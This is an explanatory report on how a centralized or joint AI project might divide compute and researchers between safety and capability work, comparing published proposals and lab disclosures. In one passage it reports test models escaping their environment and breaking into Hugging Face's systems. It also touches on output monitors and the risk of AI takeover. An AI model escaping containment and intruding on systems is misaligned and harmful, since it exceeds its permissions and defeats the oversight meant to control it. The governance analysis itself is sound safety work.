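# Reserving compute and staff for safety inside a centralized AI project

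## What would a joint AI project divide, and what is a safety share a share of?

A centralized AI project is a single organisation, run by one or more states, that does all or most of the frontier AI development in its territory. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In 2026 competing private companies build nearly all of these systems, and each company decides how much computing power and how many researchers to put into making its own systems safe. In a centralized project one management would make that decision, and the governments behind the project could write it into the founding agreement.

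Nobody has yet set up such a project. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a joint laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will have more than a billion euros in initial funding and start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, so it will have strong rivals from the start rather than a monopoly.

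### Three designs

Most proposals for a centralized project aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure facility as the only place in the world where anyone may train advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a set size and require cloud-computing companies to block them. MAGIC's staff would start from models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and redesign them so that people can interpret and set bounds on what the models do. Staff would move on to more capable models only after proving these safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper sets aside whether governments could agree to this. It acknowledges that centralization might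 slow safety research, because a diversity of groups would probably make faster progress, and suggests a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a possible compromise.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposed project on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments jointly owned communications satellites from 1964. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would invest in the project, own equity in it and vote in proportion. The consortium would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its data centres would be in the United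 States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Members would need the project's approval to train any model above a size limit outside it. The note is described as work in progress and supports the idea only tentatively, with worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a purely national project, under direct US government control, less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should start one. Her plan includes a safety and alignment division with a separate team for each line of research. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each training run at a new scale and specified internal uses of a new model. Auditors would check whether staff follow the safety rules, and another team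 would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development.

### What a monopoly might change

One argument for expecting more safety work from a centralized project is that it would face less competition. A company that moves chips from capability work to safety work risks falling behind a rival that does not. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a version of Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without worrying about being overtaken. Forethought likewise values even a short monopoly because it would let developers slow down at critical moments, and counts the ability to pause for a few months at a time as a large gain. *Taking control* (2023), a later paper on MAGIC, argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let the consortium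 study how to control powerful systems without getting locked into a race.

The designs differ greatly in how much rivalry they remove. MAGIC removes all of it, but only by assuming a worldwide ban, and the proposal does not explain how to obtain one. Forethought's consortium would invite China to join, but China might well decline. The consortium would use very large training runs to stay decisively ahead, and the author accepts that these would bring AGI sooner. An American project would end the race between American companies but would probably keep the goal of reaching AGI before China.

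A secure lead would make it easier to devote resources to safety, but the directors could instead use that lead to build stronger systems or serve more users. None of the three texts specifies what fraction of the project's compute or staff would go to safety research. It is therefore unclear whether a project without close rivals would devote a larger fraction to safety than competing companies do, and whether a rule could make its managers do so if they were inclined not to.

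### What compute is

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips over time. The natural unit for dividing it is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. Legal limits on training runs usually count arithmetic operations instead, and the two convert as follows:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical speed that a chip reaches in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip and a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. At 25 percent, reaching the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for everyone outside MAGIC would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, or a thousand chips running for a month and a half. At Denain and Wu's price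 range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $1.7 to $3.4 million. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations is a thousand times larger, so reaching it would cost billions of dollars on the same assumptions.

A centralized project does not have to own all the chips in its territory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimated that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Merging the leading laboratories would therefore leave many chips outside the project, unless governments brought those in too.

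### Where the chip-hours go

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models for paid work such as answering questions and writing code. Capability research makes AI systems more able. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

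All these uses compete for the same hardware. In a stock-market filing that Gan cites, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also warns that some of its leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its needs well if they change, so a manager cannot always switch a training cluster quickly to serving customers.

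A centralized project would also have users, but how many would depend on its design. Forethought's consortium would sell cheap, restricted access to countries that follow its rules. MAGIC would begin with specialised systems for scientific problems and share the discoveries, which could leave it with very few users in its early years and most of its chips free for research.

AI companies spend most of their research compute on smaller-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models they never release, rather than on the final training runs that produce their named models. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6 percent. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent.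 The sample is small and the estimates have wide error margins (without one family of video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent), but at all three companies most of the money went to work other than final runs.

If a treaty reserved compute for safety research equal to a tenth of every final training run, that would be about 1 percent of research compute at OpenAI's 2024 proportions.

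The size of a safety share also depends on whether it is measured in dollars, chip-hours, or operations. Denain and Wu's percentages are based on dollars. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training, because jobs fail, researchers debug, and machines wait between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. If safety research consists mainly of small experiments, its share of operations will be lower than its share of chip-hours or money.

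### Floors, caps and monitoring

The safety share is the fraction of a project's compute or staff that goes to safety research. A rule can set a floor, which is a minimum share for safety research, or a cap, which is a maximum share for capability research.

A floor on safety research and a cap on capability research can have quite different effects. Gan's model assumes, for illustration, a laboratory that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to users. A 10 percent floor for safety would force managers to find 5 more percentage points, but they could take all of them from users and leave capability research untouched. A 40 percent cap on capability research would free 10 points, but managers could give all of them to users. A government that wants both more safety research and slower capability progress would need both rules.

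Compute spent on monitoring AI systems in use should be counted separately from compute spent on safety research. A developer might, for instance, have a second model read what the first one writes and flag anything dangerous. This protects people, but the compute it takes grows with the number of users, and it produces little new knowledge about how to build safer systems. Suppose that in Gan's starting split the monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the model it watches. About 4 of the 45 points for users would then go to monitoring, and a project that counted those points as safety research could report a safety share of 9 percent instead of 5 without doing any more research.

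Some research advances both safety and capability. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example from their proposal, in which MAGIC's researchers might look for ways to reach a given level of ability with smaller opaque components, making systems easier to understand. The same methods could make the largest existing models much more powerful. Capability gains from safety work are called spillover. Because of spillover, a larger safety share does not always slow capability progress in proportion to the chip-hours it takes up.

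### Staff as a separate resource

Compute and people are separate lines in a laboratory's budget. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries.

A manager can often reassign chips within days, but a new research group takes months or years to recruit and train. Chips do little good without researchers to plan the experiments, and those researchers have to wait in a queue if they lack chips. So a rule that sets safety's share of one resource does not settle its share of the other. Suppose safety researchers make up 20 percent of a project's research staff and get 5 percent of its research compute. The project could truthfully report either percentage as its safety share, but each safety researcher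 would have about a fifth as much compute as a capability researcher.

### Shares of different totals

Percentages for safety compute are hard to compare because some people state them as a share of all compute and others as a share of research compute, meaning safety and capability research together. The conversion is one multiplication:

safety's share of all compute = safety's share of research compute × research's share of all compute

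In Gan's starting split, safety has 5 percent of all compute. Research as a whole has 55 percent, so the same safety chips make up 5 ÷ 55, or 9.1 percent, of research compute.

The gap widens when serving users takes more of the compute. According to published estimates collected by Gan, research accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and for about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. These are shares of money, and they include some safety work. The table shows what safety would get under each estimate if a rule gave it a third of research compute.

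| Case | Research, % of all compute | Safety, % of research compute | Safety, % of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting split | 55 | 9.1 | 5 |
| One-third rule, OpenAI's 2024 proportions | 75 | 33.3 | 25 |
| One-third rule, Anthropic's 2025 proportions | 60 | 33.3 | 20 |
| One-third rule, OpenAI's 2025 proportions | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

If safety had been guaranteed a fixed share of research compute at OpenAI, its share of total compute would have fallen by a third in a year because customers used more of the chips. Guaranteeing safety a minimum share of total compute would avoid this, but research managers would have to give up more of their own allocation whenever the user base grew.

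A share also differs from an amount. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a constant 5 percent share provides twice as many chip-hours after half a year. But if the promise is for a fixed number of chip-hours, an amount equal to 5 percent of total compute at signing falls to 2.5 percent after six months and 1.25 percent after a year.

The same arithmetic applies to what companies report today. Anthropic reported using about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. If research took 60 percent of all its compute, as it did in 2025, safety's share of the total would be 3.6 percent.

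## What do competing labs give to safety now?

Companies publish little about how they divide their compute, and the few available figures measure different things. Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer to have published an estimate of safety's share of its research compute. OpenAI has made a promise about safety compute and disclosed the cost of a monitoring system. For most other companies, outsiders have to rely on financial statements, rough headcounts and lists of publications.

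### Anthropic's 6 percent

From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That research total excludes the chips that served customers. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, and described its methods so that other laboratories could measure the same things, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

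The figure is the company's own estimate for a single week, and one large training run could change it a lot. If safety research uses 6 out of 100 units of compute, and a training run using 30 of the others stops for repairs, safety's share rises to 8.6 percent without any more safety research being done. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems to monitor such figures, and expects the figures to shift if developers agree to slow down.

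A lab's safety share also depends on what counts as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. A company that sorted projects by their main purpose would report a larger safety share. The paper's example is an invented company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 4 percent on research with minimal effects on capabilities, and 4 percent on programs that watch for misuse. The research with minimal effects on capabilities makes up 5.9 percent of the company's research compute, close to Anthropic's figure. If the company also counted the misuse monitors as safety research, its share would be 11.1 percent.

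Even 6 percent of research compute is a lot of money. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. If research took two thirds, 6 percent of that would be about $360 million in six months, or $14 million a week. The July week fell in the next quarter, when Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77 percent, so the real amount may have been higher.

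Anthropic cautions that safety work often needs less compute than frontier training. For example, a researcher can study how an existing model reaches its answers without training a new one. A company could therefore have many people working on safety and still report a small share of compute for it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

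Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its share of compute had never come close to 20 percent. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team at about the same time. Fortune's account rests mostly on unnamed sources, but Leike's statement supports part of it, and OpenAI published no allocation figures that would contradict it.

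The wording made it hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. "Secured" could mean only chips already in use, or it could include capacity ordered for later years. The announcement also gave no yearly schedule. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours a year. It could have given the team 20 million every year, or it could have spread 20 percent of one year's supply over four years, giving the team 5 million a year. It could also have given the team very little at first and made up the difference at the end. The four years run until July 2027, so a shortfall in the first year did not strictly break the promise.

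The words "to date" also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If that compute had doubled every six months since then, as Gan assumes, the team would have had 5 percent of the company's compute after one year and about 0.3 percent after three, even on the generous reading. Many people nevertheless remember the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI also changed its description of what the commitment was for. The original announcement was about research on controlling superintelligent systems. In the summer of 2024, after several US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, the company answered that it had always meant safety efforts across the company. On that reading, testing a product before release or filtering its answers might count towards the 20 percent.

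### The cost of monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI gave another 20 percent figure, this time for the extra compute used by safety monitoring. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new system that monitors the company's riskiest work and adds about a fifth to the compute that work uses. OpenAI introduced the system after two events. In July, models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The company said it would not pass the cost of monitoring on to customers.

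A monitoring overhead of 20 percent takes up less than 20 percent of total compute, because it is measured against only the work being monitored. If that work uses a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring adds 5 units to every 100, or 4.8 percent of the new total. If monitoring covered everything the company does, it would add 20 units to every 100, or 16.7 percent of the new total.

Compute used for monitoring does not belong in the safety share, because it rises and falls with the amount of risky work. A company that doubled its most dangerous experiments would double its monitoring compute, and could then report that it was using twice as much compute for safety. Designing a better monitor and studying what it catches are research, but both probably take far less compute than running it.

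### What a promise means when the chips are interchangeable

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, fungible pool", in the words of its securities filing, so no particular machines belong to its safety researchers. If a company with such a pool promises its safety team 10 percent of it, the team gets a place in the queue, and managers can move it down when a product launch needs the chips.

Interchangeable chips also make it easy to give safety more compute, but other teams then get less. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its supply is largely fixed in the short run. It can buy more at short notice, but at a high price. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute at well above its long-term rates.

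Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing also omits how much of the contracted capacity has been delivered and how much is in use. Because the total is unknown, an outsider could not check a promise of a percentage of "our compute" even with a full list of the safety team's computing jobs.

Anthropic has a legal duty that most companies lack. It explains on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. The duty doesn't specify a share of compute for safety, so the directors could cut that share from 6 percent to 3 and argue that they had balanced these interests properly.

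### Other companies and headcounts

No comparable compute figure seems to be public for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The evidence on DeepMind is second-hand and comes from the analyst Lennart Finke, who writes that safety researchers he knows there seem to find it harder than their counterparts elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, have disclosed more about their finances than most American ones because they had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI used these accounts to break down their spending. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, or 45 percent of its expenses, and $48 million on staff. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, or 59 percent of its expenses, and $72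 million on staff. Epoch's breakdown has no line for safety at either company or at Anthropic. Even a company that publishes detailed accounts may not reveal what share of its spending goes to safety, since ordinary accounting does not separate safety experiments from others.

Headcounts are even scarcer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 in a few months. OpenAI then had well over a thousand employees, so 16 people were at most one or two percent of its staff. These figures are one former employee's estimate, use a narrow definition of safety, and are now more than two years old. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, including those at universities and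 non-profits. Such counts mostly exclude researchers who make chatbots more reliable or less offensive, although their employers may well describe that work as safety.

### Counting papers

Publications are easier to count. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work, then estimated how safety's share had changed over time. The share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen markedly at Anthropic, which surprised Finke given Anthropic's reputation. The error margins for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Finke also warns that the method gives a post on a company's front page the same weight as an entry in an index of papers.

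Readers of Finke's cross-posted version found further problems. One pointed out that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts because they appear only on a separate alignment website. Another noted that DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its Gemini language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. That reader's main objection was that labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. Finke had assumed that labs would publish successful results after about six months, but the reader replied that they mostly do not.

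Secrecy of this kind can greatly distort the share. A laboratory might finish 20 safety projects and 180 capability projects in a year, then publish all of the safety work and a tenth of the capability work. Safety would be 10 percent of its projects but 53 percent of its publications (20 of 38).

Anthropic's *Research* page suggests such a gap. It lists 232 posts across seven teams and subjects. Alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, account for 124 of them, or 53 percent. None of the seven is a team that trains new models. Safety's share of posts is about nine times its share of research compute. This may be partly because safety work needs fewer chips and partly because the company keeps its capability research private.

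The pattern is different at academic conferences, where companies' secrecy matters less. Safety papers rose from about 0.3 percent of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to about 8 percent at the two held by autumn 2026. This is good evidence that the field has grown, but it tells us little about how companies use their chips, because much of the growth came from researchers outside the established safety organisations.

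### Does competition keep the share low?

Competition affects how laboratories behave. When the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. A manager who believes that has a strong reason to put chips into capability research.

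It is harder to show that safety would get more resources if a company had no rivals. The obvious test is to compare companies under different levels of competitive pressure, or to follow one company as its lead grows and shrinks. One company's figure for one week is not enough data for either comparison.

A low share could instead mean that safety researchers have run out of useful things to do with chips. The history of the Superalignment team counts against this, at least for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. The team had experiments it wanted to run, and according to Fortune, managers refused it the chips. Anthropic has also had more safety projects than it could pursue at once. In May 2026 it moved the target for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into another safety goal. It may have been short of people rather than compute. Neither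 case proves that the delayed work was worth more than the work that took its place.

A shortage of researchers is a more plausible explanation. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, people and chips are each only as useful as the other allows. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If safety research followed Greenblatt's formula for progress in AI software, doubling its compute without adding researchers would raise its output by about 37 percent (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). Doubling the researchers as well would double the output. The exponents for safety could be quite different, but the reasoning probably still applies, so a company with few safety researchers has grounds to give them a small share of its chips even if it has no competitors. This reasoning explains the Superalignment case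 less well, because the team was reportedly refused chips while it was still far below its promised 20 percent.

Customers also compete with safety researchers for chips. OpenAI turned down its safety team's requests while the use of ChatGPT was growing quickly. Even without rivals, a company would want to serve paying customers, and so would a centralized project that sold access to its models, as Forethought's would. MAGIC would face much less of this pressure because it would have few users at first. Removing rivals might therefore free some chips for safety, but managers could still profit from using those chips to serve customers.

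Competing companies can also slow down for safety on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Constantin, Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down. OpenAI acted after a serious breach, and it spent mainly on security, testing and monitoring. A company may find such spending easier to justify than research that could take years to help.

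Competition is probably one reason safety gets a low share of resources, but the evidence is too thin to predict how much that share would rise without it. Better data could help identify the causes. If safety researchers had as much compute per person as their colleagues and rarely had to wait for it, the shortage would be of people or ideas. Long waits for chips would suggest that managers' priorities were the cause, and regular figures from several companies would show whether those priorities changed when a rival caught up. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report such figures regularly and that outside auditors check them.

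## What fixed shares have been proposed, and on what grounds?

Four proposals since 2024 give specific numbers for how AI developers should divide their resources between safety and capability research. They were written mainly with competing companies in mind. The five designs for joint projects discussed below describe votes, checks and pauses in some detail, but none sets a share for safety.

### One third of research budgets

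The best-known proposal is from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024), who called on large technology companies and public funders in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and they wanted safety funding to be comparable to capabilities funding. They listed problems to fund, such as making systems honest and testing them for dangerous abilities, but did not estimate what solving them would cost. A one-third share would still leave capability research with up to twice as much funding as safety, while a literal reading of "comparable" would require half.

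The budget is measured in money and includes salaries. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers. It could reach one third by spending $1.5 billion on safety staff and $0.5 billion on compute for them, which would give safety only 12.5 percent of research compute. Because the call also covers ethical use, the company could count work on biased or offensive answers too.

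### Floors for customers and for safety

The forecasting group AI Futures Project sets out four options for US regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). One would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The company would publish its safety research or donate the compute to safety non-profits instead. Safety would get at least 83 percent of research compute (25 ÷ 30), compared with the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for one week in July.

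The minimum share reserved for customers accounts for most of the slowdown and lets companies keep earning money during it. The AI Futures Project thinks either this floor or a safety floor would be enough alone to slow frontier AI development, provided the government set the safety floor high enough. The group recommends using both to balance feasibility and safety. It offers 70 and 25 percent as examples, but gives no calculation that favours 25 over 20 or 30.

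The safety floor would start at about 5 percent. The group justifies this lower number by arguing that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of that compute on capability work. Regulators would then adjust the publication rules, which are meant to make disguised capability work unprofitable, until the compute produced safety results without much capability progress. After that, they would raise the floor to 25 percent. The group also suggests that companies and the government try a floor of 5 to 20 percent immediately.

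To estimate the effects, the group assumes that 25 points of safety compute would advance capabilities as much as 5 points of capability compute, a spillover of one fifth. Capabilities would then grow as if they had 10 percent of compute rather than the official 5. If the spillover were two fifths, they would grow as if they had 15 percent. A large safety floor can therefore undo part of the slowdown that the customer floor produces.

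### A quarter at a set capability score

Ptd (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, makes a more modest proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Companies would promise to give safety 25 percent of compute by the time models score 205, and a growing share after that, or governments would press them to do so.

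The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where, according to ptd, safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs; 25 is the midpoint. The trigger is also based on a nuclear comparison. The post puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 to $6 billion. It assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, which the author admits is a heavy simplification. The Chernobyl figure is about seven or eight doublings above the Binance figure, so starting from GPT-6 Astra's score of 169, the trigger falls between 203 and 208.

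The comparison with nuclear plant costs is weak. Builders of nuclear plants spend the money on equipment that engineers already know how to make, so the closest equivalent in AI is probably monitoring and other safeguards rather than research. The 20 to 30 percent share also came from a safety standard, not a spending rule. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes designers show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Designers spend what it takes to meet that standard. Applying the same approach to AI would mean setting a limit on risk and leaving the share open.

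ptd defends the 25 percent figure mainly on the grounds that companies might accept it, and hopes that a promise they can live with would set a precedent for stricter ones. ptd also calls 25 percent "obviously, not enough", since a forecasting model cited in the post puts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything at a score of about 210. But the full 25 percent would come late, because if danger really doubles every 5 points, models scoring 205 would be almost 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra before it was due.

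The headline demand also doesn't specify what the 25 percent is a share of. If it is a share of research compute, a project that divided its compute as Anthropic did in 2025 would give safety 15 percent of the total.

### Capping capability research instead

A 25 percent floor for safety with no other rule still lets capability research take the other 75 percent. In their November 2026 plan, Dean and Larsen instead limit capability research and guarantee no share for safety. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. They expect a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

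Their worked example uses a cap of 20 percent. Before the cap, the invented company gives 66 percent of its compute to capability work, including training on customer data. Cutting this to 20 percent frees 46 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to customers, 7 to programs that watch for misuse, and 7 to research with little effect on capabilities, raising that research's share from 4 to 11 percent. The cap would not require this split.

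If the same company faced only a 25 percent safety floor, it would have to raise safety's share by 21 points. Even if all of that came from capability work, capability work would keep 45 percent. If total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the company would have its old number of chips for capability work again in a little over three months, compared with about 13 months under a 15 percent cap. A floor of ordinary size is therefore a poor way to slow a company that is growing quickly. These figures don't forecast capabilities, since researchers would keep making progress in the meantime.

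| Proposal | Who would comply | Total | Minimum for safety research | Maximum for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Companies and public funders, voluntarily | Research budget | 33% | 67% |
| AI Futures Project | US companies, by law | All compute | 25% | 5% |
| ptd | Companies, by promise or under government pressure | Compute, total left open | 25% | 75% |
| Dean and Larsen | Companies, at first by promise | All compute | None | 15–20% |

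### What the joint-project designs say

Forethought's draft treaty would require development to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safeguards that tighten as models become more capable. Members with two thirds of the votes would have to approve the policy, as well as other listed decisions such as which company builds the AI and when to release a model. The division of compute is not on the list, so a simple majority could settle it, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The American government could therefore set the safety share by itself, unless the members wrote one into the treaty or the scaling policy.

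Hausenloy and colleagues make safety the purpose of MAGIC as a whole, with a "core mandate" to build models as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. Because the same people would often do both safety and development work, a separate share for safety would be hard to define. In some versions, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank" that lends processing power remotely, and safety researchers outside the project would work on fundamental problems such as interpretability. The proposal does not specify the bank's size or reserve any of it for those researchers.

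*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data. Bengio is one of its authors, but the paper does not repeat his call for a one-third share or propose another. It treats responsible development as a strategic goal and a way to attract researchers who are uneasy about secretive companies. It also argues that reliable AI would sell, because many industries will not adopt systems they cannot trust. That gives the partnership a commercial reason to fund some safety work, though customers may care little about research on systems far stronger than the ones they use. The paper puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at 5 percent and America's at 75 percent, so the partnership would start well behind and its managers would be under pressure to spend on catching up.

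*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. Belfield relies mainly on a clear lead over any rival, which he argues would let the partnership "invest the proper time and resources into security and safety", but he does not say how much is proper. The pilot project would carry out risk assessments and test its model before, during and after training, so every run would include some spending on safety. Partners would decide on a new computing cluster every one to two years, giving them regular chances to review the budget. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and merely consult its allies, so an ally that wanted more spent on safety could only complain or leave.

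Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to describing what safety staff would need. She wants separate teams for separate lines of safety research because nobody yet knows which will work. The teams could merge if one approach looked especially promising. The project would spend heavily on finding out how hard alignment is and on tests for catastrophic abilities, which she expects to be expensive. She also points out that if AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it, so she wants a hard limit on the speed-up. A fixed share of staff would offer little protection against such a large increase in review work.

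Most of these designs control when a project may take its next step but let managers decide its spending. They can still lead managers to put resources into safety. Suppose the board must accept a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before the next training run can begin. Managers who want to move quickly then have a reason to fund the research behind the safety case, but less reason to fund research that will only matter several models later.

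### Analysis, analogy and bargaining

Only the cap and the August pair of floors come with a model of their effects. In both cases the model estimates how much slower AI would advance, but not how much useful safety research the compute would produce, so it gives no grounds for preferring 25 percent to 15 or 35. The argument for starting at 5 percent is sound, but it concerns the harm a failed rule would do rather than what the research needs. One of the 25 percent figures rests on an analogy. The one-third figure comes from a judgement that safety is badly neglected, and works best as an opening demand. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent was also a round number.

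A joint project has no particular reason to adopt a number that someone chose because companies might accept it, since the project would face different rivals and have different customers. With few early users, MAGIC would have to leave most of its chips idle to meet the requirement that at least 70 percent of compute go to customers. Its founders would do better to set the shares as fractions of research compute. If they kept the August proposal's ratio of five safety chips to one capability chip, safety would get 83 percent of that compute.

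The AI Futures Project itself sees a problem with constant shares. Most of the time gained by holding capability research to a fixed percentage comes while AI systems are still fairly weak. A slowdown is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the systems can help with safety research. The group therefore wants the government to adjust the shares as measured capabilities change. As an alternative to mandatory publication, auditors could estimate how much a company's safety work adds to its capabilities and adjust the safety floor accordingly. The share in ptd's proposal also changes, rising with the capability score.

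In the long term, the group would prefer to limit risk rather than fix shares. It gives the example of a ceiling of 1 percent a month on each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors. Even this ceiling is very permissive, because three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 40 percent in 17 months. A company could meet the ceiling by whatever means worked best, such as choosing a less efficient but safer design, and could move faster when it had good evidence of safety.

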